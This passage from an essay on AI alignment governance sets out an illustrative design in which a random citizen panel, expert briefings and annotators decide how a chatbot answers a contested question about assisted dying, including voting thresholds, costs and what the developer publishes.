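Coyne compares a company's own panel to an agency that a government sets up and then leaves alone, in reply to the worry that such a panel can never be independent. The comparison shows that an institution can deliberately give up power. But a government agency usually has a law behind it and courts that can enforce it, while a developer could quickly abolish its panel. The developer's promise to follow the panel would mean more if it were part of a contract or if an outside body ran the process.

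### A worked design for one contested question

Coyne recommends splitting labels by subject and choosing the right role for each, for example extension for style, evidence for facts and authority for political controversies. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) also aims to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge. The design below applies the same idea to a user's question about whether her country should legalise assisted dying. The numbers are illustrative.

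**Company policy sets the limits.** Before recruiting the panel, the developer publishes a short list of rules the panel can't change. The chatbot must obey the law and never encourage anyone to end their life. If the user might be asking about herself, the chatbot follows a separate policy that clinicians helped write. The developer takes responsibility for these rules and doesn't present them as the public's choice.

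**Experts check the facts.** Doctors, lawyers and researchers from both sides of the debate write a briefing on existing laws, who can use them and what is known about their effects. They mark where the evidence is disputed. Experts also check the factual claims in the chatbot's answers, but they don't decide whether the chatbot should support a change in the law.

**A panel decides how the chatbot treats the controversy.** The developer recruits 1,000 adults at random, plus 350 more people with serious disabilities, who would otherwise make up about 50 of the panel. Nobody has to pass a test of agreement with the company. Panellists read the briefing, discuss it in small groups and look at full answers to real questions. They can add options of their own, or say that they have no preference. Then they mark every option they would find acceptable:

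| Default answer | Whole panel | Panellists with serious disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides, no opinion | 78% | 74% |
| The same, plus the latest opinion poll | 81% | 48% |
| An opinion, if the user asks for one | 55% | 35% |
| No answer | 30% | 41% |

The version with the opinion poll would win a simple count. But the developer announced before the vote that an option needed at least 60% support both from the whole panel and from the people most affected, so the version without the poll wins. This rule prevents a majority from ignoring a group with more at stake, but it doesn't avoid Arrow's result, since people still have to decide what they mean by "acceptable", and the developer chose the 60%. If no option had reached 60% in both groups, the developer would have had to go back to the panel or say openly that it was deciding for itself.

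**Annotators apply the decision.** A small, trained team then compares thousands of answers using the panel's rule. The team can be supervised as closely as the InstructGPT contractors were. High agreement among the annotators is a good sign, because their job is to apply the panel's judgement instead of the company's. After training, some panellists check a random sample of the chatbot's answers to see whether they follow the panel's decision.

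If each panellist spends three hours on this at $15.50 an hour, the panel's total pay comes to about $63,000. Recruitment, expert advice and staff would add a good deal to that. Repeating this for every question a chatbot gets would be far too expensive, but it's affordable for a few dozen subjects on which people are deeply divided.

**The developer publishes enough for outsiders to check the result.** That includes:

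- who chose the question and wrote the options;
- how the developer recruited the panel, how many people refused and whom it excluded;
- the briefing, the instructions and the rule for combining votes;
- anonymised results for each group, unless a group is so small that people could be identified;
- how often the trained chatbot followed the decision;
- any part of the decision that the company rejected, with its reasons and the name of the person responsible.

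The developer could still keep awkward subjects away from the panel. To prevent that, panellists or an outside body should choose some of the questions. A panel in one country also has no claim to decide for another, so the developer would have to repeat the process in each other country or admit that people there are getting a default someone else chose.
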